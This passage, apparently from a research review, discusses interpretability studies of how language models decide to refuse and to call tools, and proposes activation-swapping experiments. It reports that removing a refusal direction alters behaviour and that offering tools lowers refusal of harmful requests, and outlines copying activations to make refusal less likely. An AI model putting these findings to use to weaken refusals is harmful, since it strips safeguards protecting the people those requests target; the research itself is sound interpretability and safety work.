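*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It identifies a refusal direction in each of five models and removes it when tools are available. This changed the rate at which the models called any tool by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points, but the rate rose in some model families and fell in others. If the direction carried a general signal to decline, removing it should have raised the rate in all of them. Refusing and calling a tool therefore seem to interact without depending on one common signal, though some of the change may come from the removal disturbing the model.

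In four of the five models, harmful requests produced less activation along the refusal direction when tools were available. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models refused fewer harmful requests when the prompt contained tools, and fewer still when it told them to act. The activation began to fall when the tools appeared in the prompt, before any explicit instruction to call one. The scaffold may weaken refusal by making tool calls the default, or by making a harmful request look more like an ordinary task.

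Different kinds of refusal may still share part of their mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found separate directions for eleven kinds of declined request and steered models along each one while they answered harmful prompts. The reason the models gave most often for declining varied with the direction. Sometimes it was that the request was unethical, and sometimes that the model lacked the ability or that the request was unclear. Together with the earlier evidence of a shared core, this suggests that a model may have a common signal to decline and separate signals for the reason.

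Researchers could run a stronger test by removing the refusal direction when the model is offered an irrelevant but harmless tool, and removing the semantic route's links when it receives a harmful request with no tools available. If removing the direction affected only refusals of harmful requests, and removing the links affected only decisions not to call irrelevant tools, the mechanisms would be largely separate, at least in that model.

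### How far the labels extend

Even a well-supported label would cover only the conditions researchers tested. Most of the tool-use experiments measure the first token, which can overstate how often steering selects the intended tool. When Wu and colleagues steered models with 150 tools available, the first token almost always matched the intended tool, but the models completed the intended name in only 20 to 25 per cent of cases because many names began with the same token.

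Results from single requests may not extend to longer tasks. In 20 airline service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced models' tool choices with the choices indicated by the models' activations. The success rate fell by as much as 30 points or rose by as much as 5, depending on the model. Gong and colleagues tested their vector at single points in long conversations, but did not test whether it affected task completion.

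Both main studies of the decision to call a tool switched off written reasoning, and a model that reasons in writing could check relevance in a different way. The largest commercial systems may also use different internal mechanisms from these small open-weight models.

### An experiment to separate relevance from fit

The most useful next experiment would vary relevance and parameter fit independently, then swap the model's internal state for only one of them. It would need all four combinations, including the one Liu and colleagues left out, a relevant tool with parameters that don't fit. Every parameter would be optional, so that a missing value wouldn't be a good reason to ask the user for more information.

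Take the question about the Canadian PlayStation Store, and run it once with each of these tools:

- **Recipient run:** a Switch tool that takes a game title and a region, so it is irrelevant but its parameters fit.
- **Donor run:** a PlayStation tool that takes a title and an option for downloadable content, so it is relevant but its parameters don't fit.

The question is identical in both runs, so its tokens match one to one even if the tool definitions differ in length. Researchers could therefore swap activations at those tokens, before the tool-call signal forms.

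They would first estimate a relevance direction r from other tools, by subtracting the average activation for irrelevant tools from the average for relevant ones. Each average would contain equal numbers of fitting and non-fitting tools. A fit direction would come from the opposite comparison. After removing any overlap between the two directions and scaling r to length 1, they would replace only the recipient's position along r:

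new activation = h + (r · h_donor − r · h) r

Here h is the recipient's activation and h_donor is the donor's. The same formula with the fit direction would exchange only the state for parameter fit. The two exchanges have different predictions:

| State copied from the donor | If the labels are correct | If both states only reflect the approaching decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Calls increase, as if a PlayStation tool took a title and region | Calls move towards the donor's rate |
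| Parameter fit | Calls decrease, as if a Switch tool had no region parameter | Calls move towards the donor's rate |

Swapping the "semantic" state between two runs and swapping the "structural" state between the same two runs should shift the call rate in opposite directions if the labels are correct, but in the same direction if both states only reflect the decision. The analysis would have to include cases whether or not the model originally called the tool, and compare the results with swaps along random directions.

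To help show what the relevance state means, researchers could ask the model a second question: whether the tool can serve the request, without letting it make a call. Exchanging the relevance state should change the answer, while exchanging the fit state should have little effect. Some requests should also describe the console without naming it, so that the model can't answer just by matching product names.

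A failed exchange would be harder to interpret. The model might spread the information over many directions or positions, so a simple average could miss it. An automated search could find more effective directions, but Lin and Liu warn that such searches can produce spurious matches. Researchers would therefore need to test the directions on new tools.

Much of the data for a similar experiment on refusal already exists, because Klerings and colleagues wrote harmful and harmless requests in eight grammatical forms. Researchers could copy activations from a harmless command (the donor) into a harmful conditional sentence (the recipient). Copying only the harm state should make refusal less likely, while copying only the grammar state should make it more likely. Because the two requests are worded differently, researchers would have to copy activations at the template tokens after the request,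 before those tokens mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.
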